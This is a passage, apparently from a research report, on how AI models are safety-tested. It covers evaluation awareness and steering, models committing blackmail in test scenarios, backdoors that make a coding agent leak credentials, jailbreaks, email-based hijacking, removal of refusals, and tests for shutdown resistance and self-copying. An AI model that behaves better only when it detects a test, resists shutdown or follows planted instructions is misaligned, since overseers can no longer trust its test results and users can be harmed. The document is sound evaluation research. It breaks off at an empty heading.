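Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

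The easiest way to detect evaluation awareness is to count how often a model's reasoning mentions that it might be in a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on chat and robot control. On hazardous tasks, such mentions appeared in 255 of 660 episodes (39%) for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 85 of 660 (13%) for Kimi K3. Relabelling the reasoning with a broader definition raised the figures only to 42% and 16%. DeepSeek's model also mentioned a possible test in 31% of episodes with harmless tasks, so danger was not the main trigger.

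These rates depend heavily on the test. The research firm Neo Research scored Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness, GLM-5.1 at 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 17% on a version of Anthropic's misalignment test, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness.

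A tester can also ask a model whether a conversation looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) does this with prompts alone, so it works through an API. The prompts have to suit each model family, because using the same set for every family underestimated awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC.

Even a well-chosen question can miss what the model represents internally. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that rewriting test items pushed the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's answers below chance. A probe on the same model still had an AUROC of at least 0.98, so the model still represented the information that its answers no longer reflected. That probe used logistic regression. A simpler probe, built from average differences like Heidari and colleagues', stayed near chance, so a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing.

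A successful probe also doesn't show which outputs the awareness affected. Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's probe score with the grade for the model's response and found correlations below 0.19 in every model and layer. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was weaker than the one for a random direction.

#### Testing whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can check whether steering works by training a model to react to tests in a known way. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in ordinary use. Adding a steering vector made the model act as if it were in ordinary use even during an evaluation. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers knew what behaviour to look for, and an auditor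 usually doesn't.

UK AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated Anthropic's steering method on the open-weight model GLM-5, in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail, and found a serious problem. A control vector, built from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed the blackmail rate about as much as the vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" led to frequent mentions of a test and no blackmail. This account comes from Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, which carries an AI-generated label but describes the design in some detail.

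A change in blackmail after steering doesn't show that evaluation awareness caused the original behaviour if a vector about bookshelves has the same effect. The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real adjustment to tests. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found that evaluation steering affected Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks in ways that random vectors of matched size did not. The models and tasks were different, but random vectors may also be too weak a control, since most correspond to nothing the model uses.

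The kind of test a model expects also matters. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that, in scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage, a model behaved worse when steered to expect an automated grader and better when steered to expect a human evaluator. In a blackmail scenario, the only effect was a slight improvement when the model expected an automated grader.

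#### What an API user can learn

Some of the most effective experiments don't need the weights. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a marker when a prompt resembles an evaluation. Stating in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Prompts changed the marker more than steering did.

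An API user can run the same kind of comparison on a closed model, or vary how realistic a scenario is and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including the closed model Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined the models' evaluation awareness, meaning how well they could distinguish tests from deployment.

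An API user can't look for test awareness that a model never expresses in its text. If a closed model behaves the same in every version of a scenario, it may be unaware of the test, aware but unaffected, or behaving well throughout because it recognised every version as a test. A probe could help separate these cases, though the low correlations and the bookshelf result show that it would not be enough on its own.

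### Retesting the same model years later

A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. A researcher can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights with the prompts, code and settings, so others can repeat the test on the same model years later. Models choose tokens partly at random, so individual answers will vary and researchers have to compare rates. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 questions and published their code, which lets others check the numbers and the grading.

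The developer of a closed model decides how long each version remains available. An evaluator who recorded the excessive flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could not confirm the finding after OpenAI withdrew that version. Even if a developer keeps a dated version online, outsiders can't verify that the filters around it are unchanged.

Running a model through a hosting company weakens this advantage, because the host may use a compressed version. Evaluators can avoid this by running the original file on their own servers, as CAISI has done. Repeating the training would also require the data and code, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge.

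### How far open weights make a model auditable

Open weights let many more people audit a model and use methods that an API does not allow. The strongest objection to calling the models auditable is that developers rarely disclose the training data. A probe may show that a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but auditors can't tell from the weights whether it learned to do so from web pages about AI testing, from the developer's own safety exercises or from another model's outputs.

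#### Fully open models

Ai2 publishes the training data and code for its Olmo models, along with copies of the weights from different stages of training. Heidari and colleagues used these copies to find out when evaluation awareness appeared. The table shows the percentage of outputs with at least a weak sign of it.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Olmo 3, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
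| After fine-tuning on example answers | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| After training on preferred answers | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| After reasoning training | 3.2 | 6.1 |

A probe could already separate tests from ordinary use in the base models. Fine-tuning on example answers made the separation clearer, and the probe's direction hardly changed after that. In the larger model, mentions of being tested rose again after reasoning training. An auditor could therefore start by searching the fine-tuning examples, which is possible for Olmo 3 but not for DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. But Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as the larger Olmo model, so evaluation awareness may develop differently in it.

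#### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, because testers who don't know the trigger would include it only by chance.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes two demonstrations of planting backdoors in models. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to plant one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran inside a programming agent and the backdoor was triggered, the model disclosed a project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

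White-box access gives an auditor more ways to search for a backdoor, but no guarantee of finding it. A developer's signature can show that no redistributor or other third party altered the file after publication, but not that the developer's own training didn't introduce a backdoor. Closed models could contain backdoors too, and outsiders have fewer ways to find them, although customers of a closed service don't risk using a copy altered by a third party.

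#### Hardware and transfer

An auditor needs at least 20 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold Kimi K3's weights. Experiments on activations require more computing power. Heidari and colleagues left two of their six models, with 31 and 49 billion parameters, out of their steering experiments because they lacked the computing power. In practice, white-box study of the largest open-weight models is mostly limited to companies, governments and well-funded laboratories.

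Results from open-weight models may also not apply to closed ones. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* took four steering strategies from Anthropic's Claude reports and tested them on Kimi K2.5. Only the one based on the contrast between fiction and reality worked, and it also changed how harmfully the model behaved. If methods transfer this poorly from Claude to Kimi, there is little reason to expect findings about Kimi to hold for Claude without a separate test.

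No level of access solves the problem of predicting how a model will behave outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much beyond the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### What closed developers offer outside evaluators

Anthropic has published results from steering Claude, but outsiders can't repeat the experiments. UK AISI's experiment tested Anthropic's method on GLM-5, so it couldn't show whether the results for Claude were right.

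Outside reviewers can still challenge a developer's reasoning if they have enough access and freedom to publish. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research and publicly said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected, among other things, to the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

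On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to go further and embed independent evaluators in the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The main arrangements that followed were these:

| Evaluator | Developer | Date | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, owned by Accenture | Anthropic | September | Anthropic pays for the work |
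| METR | Anthropic | 15 October | Six staff with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | 15 October | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 16 November | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | 16 November | Studies model internals, mainly to monitor training |
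| METR and Transluce | OpenAI | 16 November | Separate assessments |

The METR agreement comes closest to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted content. METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. Anyone can read an open-weight model's architecture in its published code.

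OpenAI's terms are narrower. Evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on the assessment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that this falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But Apollo can examine training data, unreleased models and copies from different stages of training, which would let it investigate where evaluation awareness comes from in ways that nobody can with Kimi K3's weights.

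Independence is harder to secure because the developers choose their evaluators. Faculty's position is especially awkward because Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators had written an open letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

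Staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

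## Testing safeguards and behaviour as released

A safety test can measure what a model is able to do, what it will do as released, or what it would do after someone modified it. A single score can't measure all three. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks but refuses half the tasks, regardless of difficulty. It will score about 30%, the same as a model that attempts all 100 but can solve only 30. The first model is more dangerous because anyone who gets past its refusals can double its score.

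### Which test answers which question

| Question | Closed model | Open-weight model | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | System-level safeguards off and as few refusals as possible | Downloaded weights with the settings the developer recommends | Counting a refusal as a lack of ability |
| What does it agree to do as released? | The public service with its filters on | Downloaded weights, for people who run the model themselves; the developer's service, for its customers | Using one of the two open-weight results in place of the other |
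| What would it do once modified? | A version fine-tuned through the API, if the developer allows this | Weights that the tester has altered | Guessing the answer from the unmodified model's refusals |

A tester can set up every configuration of an open-weight model without asking anyone. But only the developer of a closed model can switch off its filters, so outsiders need the developer's help to measure its full ability. Refusals can make this measurement impossible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, could not finish a hacking benchmark on it.

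Trained refusals can lower a capability score even with the filters off, and removing them means modifying the model.

### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, kept the first two questions apart. CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers, not through Z.ai's service or any other host's. It chose a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor a setup mistake had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on one science test and one mathematics test.

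CAISI changed the closed models' configuration according to what it was measuring:

| Models | Capability tests | Safeguard and hijacking tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed US models | System-level safeguards off | System-level safeguards on, as the public gets them |
| GLM-5.2 and other open-weight models | Weights with no added filters | Weights with no added filters |

Every model kept its trained refusals throughout. CAISI did not test any version from which someone had removed them.

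In the capability tests, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60% on the same test in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4.

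### What GLM-5.2 refused

To test whether models refuse to help with hacking, CAISI wrote 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage and evading security defences. It gave each one a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. Another model graded whether each response fully complied. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the responses contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help but give a useless answer.

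GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its responses less detailed.

GLM-5.2 behaved very differently when CAISI tested it as an agent. On ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark built from Chrome vulnerabilities, CAISI counted how many messages a model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. The sample is small, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still get through ten without a refusal about 6% of the time. But UK AISI and CAISI had a similar result with Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

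CAISI concludes that GLM-5.2's safeguards depend on a request being framed as openly malicious. This is a hard problem for any developer, because a security team may need a working exploit to judge how serious a flaw is, and its request can look exactly like an attacker's. If Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 to refuse all exploit development, the model would also refuse defenders. A closed service can also consider who the customer is, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that losing such controls matters especially in fields like hacking, where the same skill serves attack and defence.

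GLM-5.2 answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail, though it answered fewer than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer counted as a safeguard failure even though it would have been of little use.

The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-hacking or dual-use biology tasks, and that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these fields. The hacking result agrees with CAISI's results on its ten exploit tasks. It is also consistent with the refusals of the 30 openly malicious requests, because a model can refuse a request that mentions a crime and still do the same work when the request doesn't mention one. A headline refusal rate for GLM-5.2 could therefore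 be close to zero or well above half, depending on how the tester words the tasks.

### Resistance to hijacking

An agent that reads email or documents can come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. If it follows them instead of its user's, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI tests for this with HijackEval, which gives the model a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents:

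1. CAISI defined four things an attacker might want the agent to do and three places to hide the instructions, which makes 12 combinations.
2. For each model and combination, it tried 31 publicly available attacks on a development set of cases and picked the most successful.
3. It then measured how often that attack worked on a separate set of cases.

The separate set matters because the best of 31 attacks will usually have scored slightly higher by chance. If CAISI had chosen and scored the attack on the same cases, the success rate would have included that chance increase.

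None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Z.ai could have trained the model on published attacks, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This second test is weaker evidence than the first because it ran the search only five times and covered only one attacker goal and one place to hide the attack.

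### Why the results are a lower bound on misuse

CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, because it measured only what people could get from the model by prompting. The reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let *P* be the most harmful help anyone could get from a model through prompts alone, and let *M* be the most they could get if they were also free to modify it. Leaving the model unmodified is one of the choices open to them, so *M* can't be smaller than *P*. A tester tries only some of the possible prompts, so:

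harmful help found in the test ≤ *P* ≤ *M*

The first part also applies to closed models. Thirty public jailbreaks are a small sample, and a determined person might find a better one. The Next Web reports that another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, meaning wordings that work across many requests, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can respond by changing its filters, and can refuse to let customers fine-tune the model.

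For an open-weight model, a bad result on such a test is therefore more informative than a good one. When GLM-5.2 works through ten exploit tasks without refusing, anyone with the weights can expect similar compliance. Its refusal of an openly malicious request still matters for people who only prompt the model, but it predicts little about how the model will respond once someone has altered the weights.

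The bound applies to the help a model gives, and it holds only if the tester judged that help correctly. The biology test could have overstated the help by counting wrong answers. The bound does not cover actual harm, which also depends on whether the user has the skill, materials and intention to act on an answer.

Hijacking is different because the person who controls the weights is the likely victim and has no reason to weaken the protection. A company that runs GLM-5.2 unmodified keeps whatever resistance Z.ai trained into it. Fine-tuning the model for other work could accidentally remove some of that resistance, so the company would have to repeat the test afterwards.

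### Comparing a model with no filter to a filtered service

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without any filter to US models with their filters on. This was a fair comparison for judging misuse, because a person who wants harmful help can run GLM-5.2 without a filter but can't get Opus 4.8 without whatever safeguards Anthropic has placed around it.

The comparison is a less fair measure of how well Z.ai trained its model, because filters may have produced some of the US models' refusals. CAISI could have separated the effects of filters and training by sending the same requests to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with system-level safeguards off, as they were in its capability tests. It ran the safeguard tests only on the public versions, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from training.

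The comparison doesn't describe what Z.ai's own customers get either. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's service or another host might give different results, particularly for safeguards and security. DeepSeek's tests of R1 with and without its filter showed that the difference can be large.

Running GLM-5.2 privately also requires at least ten processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, because its 753 billion parameters fill about 753 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. A casual misuser is more likely to use a hosting company, and CAISI did not test any filters such companies may have. An organised group could rent the processors, so testing the weights on their own is right for the worst case, but testing the popular hosts would give a better picture of everyday misuse.

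Businesses that run an open-weight model can add filters. Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. According to The Next Web, Mistral says it performs as well as models seven times its size. A hospital or bank could use such a filter to control what its staff and customers do with GLM-5.2, but the filter offers no protection against someone who runs the model to misuse it.

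### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of safeguards in three Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek (R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1) and four US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). With a common jailbreak, the updated R1, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents built on the updated R1 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

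Less than ten months later, GLM-5.2 resisted both kinds of attack far better. The two evaluations used different requests and attacks, so the size of the improvement can't be calculated from their scores. But those differences probably don't fully explain such a large change, since even the best of 30 jailbreaks failed on most requests.

In the 2026 assessment, GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 against both jailbreaks and hijacking, so the improvement was not general among open-weight developers. A developer's training choices seem to matter a good deal, at least for attacks that rely on prompts. The 2025 evaluation included an open-weight US model, gpt-oss, but CAISI's announcement gives only a combined figure for the US models' responses to jailbreaks. Readers therefore can't tell whether gpt-oss, without a filter, did as well as the closed US models.

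CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. Its 2025 announcement quoted the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. This is a reason to want independent confirmation of its findings. CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2 is more measured and reports strengths as well as weaknesses, and SaferAI reached similar conclusions about exploit work. Anyone can download the models, but CAISI keeps its hijacking and safeguard tests private, so others can't repeat them exactly. Publishing the questions would allow others to repeat the tests, but it would also let developers train on them.

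Timing limits how useful these tests can be. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July. Businesses could use the results to decide whether to adopt the model, but the results came too late to affect Z.ai's decision to publish the weights.

### What developers publish at release

Until an outside assessment appears, people rely on what the developer discloses. Closed developers often publish a system card, which describes a model's risks, tests and protections. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, in December 2025. It describes the agent's isolated environment and internet access, as well as safety training against misuse for hacking and against actions that destroy data, and it separately assesses dangerous capabilities. The isolation and the limits on internet access are part of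 OpenAI's product, not the model itself, so the developer of an open-weight model could only recommend them in a similar document.

Amazon reports in more depth on one danger, that a model could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) judges whether a closed model stays within a safety threshold for such help, using automated tests and independent "uplift" studies involving people. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. These studies come closer to real misuse than automated questions, which are easy to repeat but don't reproduce the back-and-forth of somebody working with a model. On its four automated datasets, Amazon compared Nova 2.0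 Lite only with its own Nova 1.0 Pro and Nova Premier, so the results don't show how it would perform against a competitor's model.

Z.ai disclosed much less about GLM-5.2. CAISI looked for the company's own results in four areas and found them only for overall capability, not for hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. Z.ai also published no safety framework for the model, according to The Next Web. It was more cautious with GLM-5.3 that August. Z.ai planned to delay publishing the weights by two weeks, and during the delay it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, Axios reported.

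Other open-weight developers disclose far more than Z.ai did. *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) each describe the developer's safety tests. The K2-Horizon models are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Model | What the developer tested |
|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, six sizes | 88 English chat tasks, with 16,458 scored answers per model; 311 agent tasks, including malicious requests, hijacking attempts and harmless work |
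| Beam | Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons; whether the model attempts actions such as resisting shutdown, copying itself or sabotaging an evaluation |
| Apertus 1.5 | Whether versions with their refusals removed would help someone make an indiscriminate weapon at home |

The K2-Horizon tests are more useful than Amazon's in one respect. The developer put rival models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, through the same tests, so the results can be compared directly. The harmless agent tasks also help, because a model that refused everything would do badly on them. But in the chat tests the automated judge graded only final answers, so it could have missed harmful text in the reasoning traces.

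The Beam audits test for misaligned actions, meaning harmful things a model does without anyone asking. Testers give the model an opportunity to do something such as evade oversight or acquire unauthorised permissions, and see whether it tries. This measures the model's tendencies more than its skill, so the results could be distorted if the model recognises that it is being tested. The results also apply only to the weights as released. For chemical weapons, the developer used third-party tests as well as its own and judged Beam comparable to other open-weight models.

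Apertus 1.5's developer tested what the model would do once modified, which is the third question in the opening table and one that most release documents don't address. The modified versions wrote realistic-looking instructions, but none of the answers the developer examined was sufficient on its own or went beyond what is already on the web. The test left out biological and nuclear weapons because the developer assumed an attacker working at home without specialised equipment. The developer also found that refusal rates varied between languages and were lower in the one low-resource language it tried. A safety score based only on English, like K2-Horizon's for chat, may therefore overstate safety for users of other languages.

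Many people who download a model will see only its model card, the summary page that accompanies the file. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) searched these cards for safety-related terms and compared their texts. Cards from the same developer resembled each other, which suggests that company habits determine their content. A model's download count did not predict how complete its card was. DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the thinly and the more fully documented ones.

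Many cards' safety sections contained a general warning about harmful content but didn't describe how the developer had tested for it, what had gone wrong or which attacks weakened the safeguards. Counting terms doesn't measure the quality of the tests behind a card, and a thin card may accompany a thorough technical report. Even so, a business choosing between models can do little with a general warning. Casper and colleagues found a similar gap in what cards disclose about training data. Developers often don't state how much harmful material they filtered out, which makes it hard to work out why filtering has succeeded in some models and failed in others.

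Tse and colleagues propose that cards for reasoning models record whether extended reasoning is on, whether the safety monitor checks the whole trace or just the final output, and what risk remains. A reader could then see, for example, that an unsafe rate covers only final answers. Tse and colleagues also recommend giving auditors full access before release. With that access, CAISI could have reported on GLM-5.2 while Z.ai still had time to act on the findings.

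## Testing what a model can do after it is modified

CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so its tests could not measure how much help the model might give after someone altered it. In a worst-case evaluation, testers alter the weights themselves, as a capable attacker might, and measure the most harmful ability they can produce. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025 and called the method malicious fine-tuning.

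### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker can train a model to stop refusing, which lets it use abilities it already has, or train it in a dangerous subject, which gives it new ones. The model in the previous section's example would go from solving about 30 of 100 hacking tasks to solving about 60 once it stopped refusing. If training in hacking then taught it to solve another ten, it would solve 70, and removing the refusals would account for 30 of the 40 tasks gained.

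Testers should report the gain from removing a model's safeguards separately from the gain from teaching it new skills, because the two require different resources. Casper and colleagues write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so someone who wants to misuse a model can often download one of these. Teaching a model a dangerous skill takes suitable data, expertise and more computing power.

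*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety gap" to mean the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this gap widens as models get larger. If so, a released model's refusals become a worse guide to its danger with each larger generation.

Tse and colleagues also say that tests on modified models give tighter upper bounds on the danger than ordinary tests do, but that holds only if the testers are at least as good as any attacker. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) says more cautiously that such tests can give only a lower bound, since someone may find a better attack. A worst-case evaluation raises the lower bound from CAISI's prompts, often by a lot, but the true worst case could still be higher.

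### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a strong attacker with expertise in machine learning, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure US dollar computing budget. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. OpenAI's staff acted as the attacker, using the company's own training tools, which few outsiders could match.

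They tested biology and hacking, two of the three areas that OpenAI tracks under its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide when a model's abilities call for stronger protection. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that. The framework's "High" level in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

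Wallace and colleagues produced one version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe requests but kept its general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible at hacking, with access to a computer terminal. OpenAI has not released any of these versions.

For comparison, they used OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High in both areas. They tested o3 without refusals in biology, but used the public version for hacking because it refused only 0.7% of those tasks. They also compared the model fine-tuned for biology with three open-weight models that they did not fine-tune: DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

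#### Biology

The four main tests mostly use harmless questions that stand in for steps an attacker would find difficult. The table compares the modified gpt-oss with the other models.

| Test | What it covers | Expert score | Against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 80% | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
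| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing failed experiments from protocols that are not online | – | Worse | Clearly better |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After modification, it did better than the experts on that test but still did worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the removal of refusals. The extra subject training seems to have mattered less.

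The unmodified gpt-oss already outscored the other open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench, so its lead there did not come from malicious fine-tuning. On most of the other tests, Wallace and colleagues found that at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss run without a browser, which they consider the closest like-for-like comparison.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the updated R1 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for this comparison.

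#### Hacking

Malicious fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. OpenAI trained the model on easier capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The modified model did slightly better on those than the original, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On five simulated networks, every model failed every time unless it got hints.

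The original gpt-oss never refused these hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser did not help much either, because the modified model did not try to use it 74% of the time and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, which had little to do with hacking.

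An attacker could also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. Someone searching published code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably alert its owner.

These results are for gpt-oss, a model from August 2025. Kimi K3 has since completed a long simulated attack without any malicious fine-tuning, though on a different network from OpenAI's five. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it was a poor agent, we can infer little from its results about how much hacking training would improve a better one.

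### From test scores to a decision to release

Wallace and colleagues report that their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The argument has two conclusions, and each depends on several premises:

1. OpenAI's staff got about as much out of gpt-oss as a skilled attacker could.
2. The tests cover the abilities that an attacker would need most.
3. The modified gpt-oss was, on the whole, less capable than o3.
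4. OpenAI was right to place o3 below High.
5. So gpt-oss is below High even after modification.
6. Other open-weight models were already nearly as capable in biology.
7. So publishing gpt-oss adds little to what attackers can already get.

The fifth and seventh statements are the conclusions. They can fail separately, because a model could be very dangerous and add nothing to equally dangerous models already available, or be the best open-weight model and still be harmless. The weaknesses in the study affect the two conclusions differently:

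| Weakness | Estimate of gpt-oss's own danger | Estimate of what it adds to other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did not fine-tune the rivals and mostly tested them without a browser | No effect | Too high |
| More data, better tools or additional pre-training might have got more out of gpt-oss | Too low | Too low |
| The assumed attacker could not retrain the model on a very large scale | Too low | Too low |
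| OpenAI used methods that few attackers have | Too high for most attackers | Probably too high for most attackers |
| Most tests are harmless substitutes for real tasks | Could be either | Could be either |
| Some scores vary by several points through chance | Could be either | Could be either |

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. For instance, their hacking data contained no examples of real, previously unknown flaws, and their model worked with fairly basic tools. They also did not try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

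The conclusion that gpt-oss added little is better supported than the conclusion that it is below High. Anyone who could modify gpt-oss could also modify Kimi K2 or R1, and fine-tuning those models would probably have narrowed gpt-oss's lead. That would offset at least some of the capability that OpenAI's staff failed to elicit from their own model. Nothing similar offsets weak elicitation in judging whether gpt-oss is below High. The margin in biology was also small, since the modified model matched o3 on SecureBio's tests and o3 was close to the High threshold.

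### METR's review

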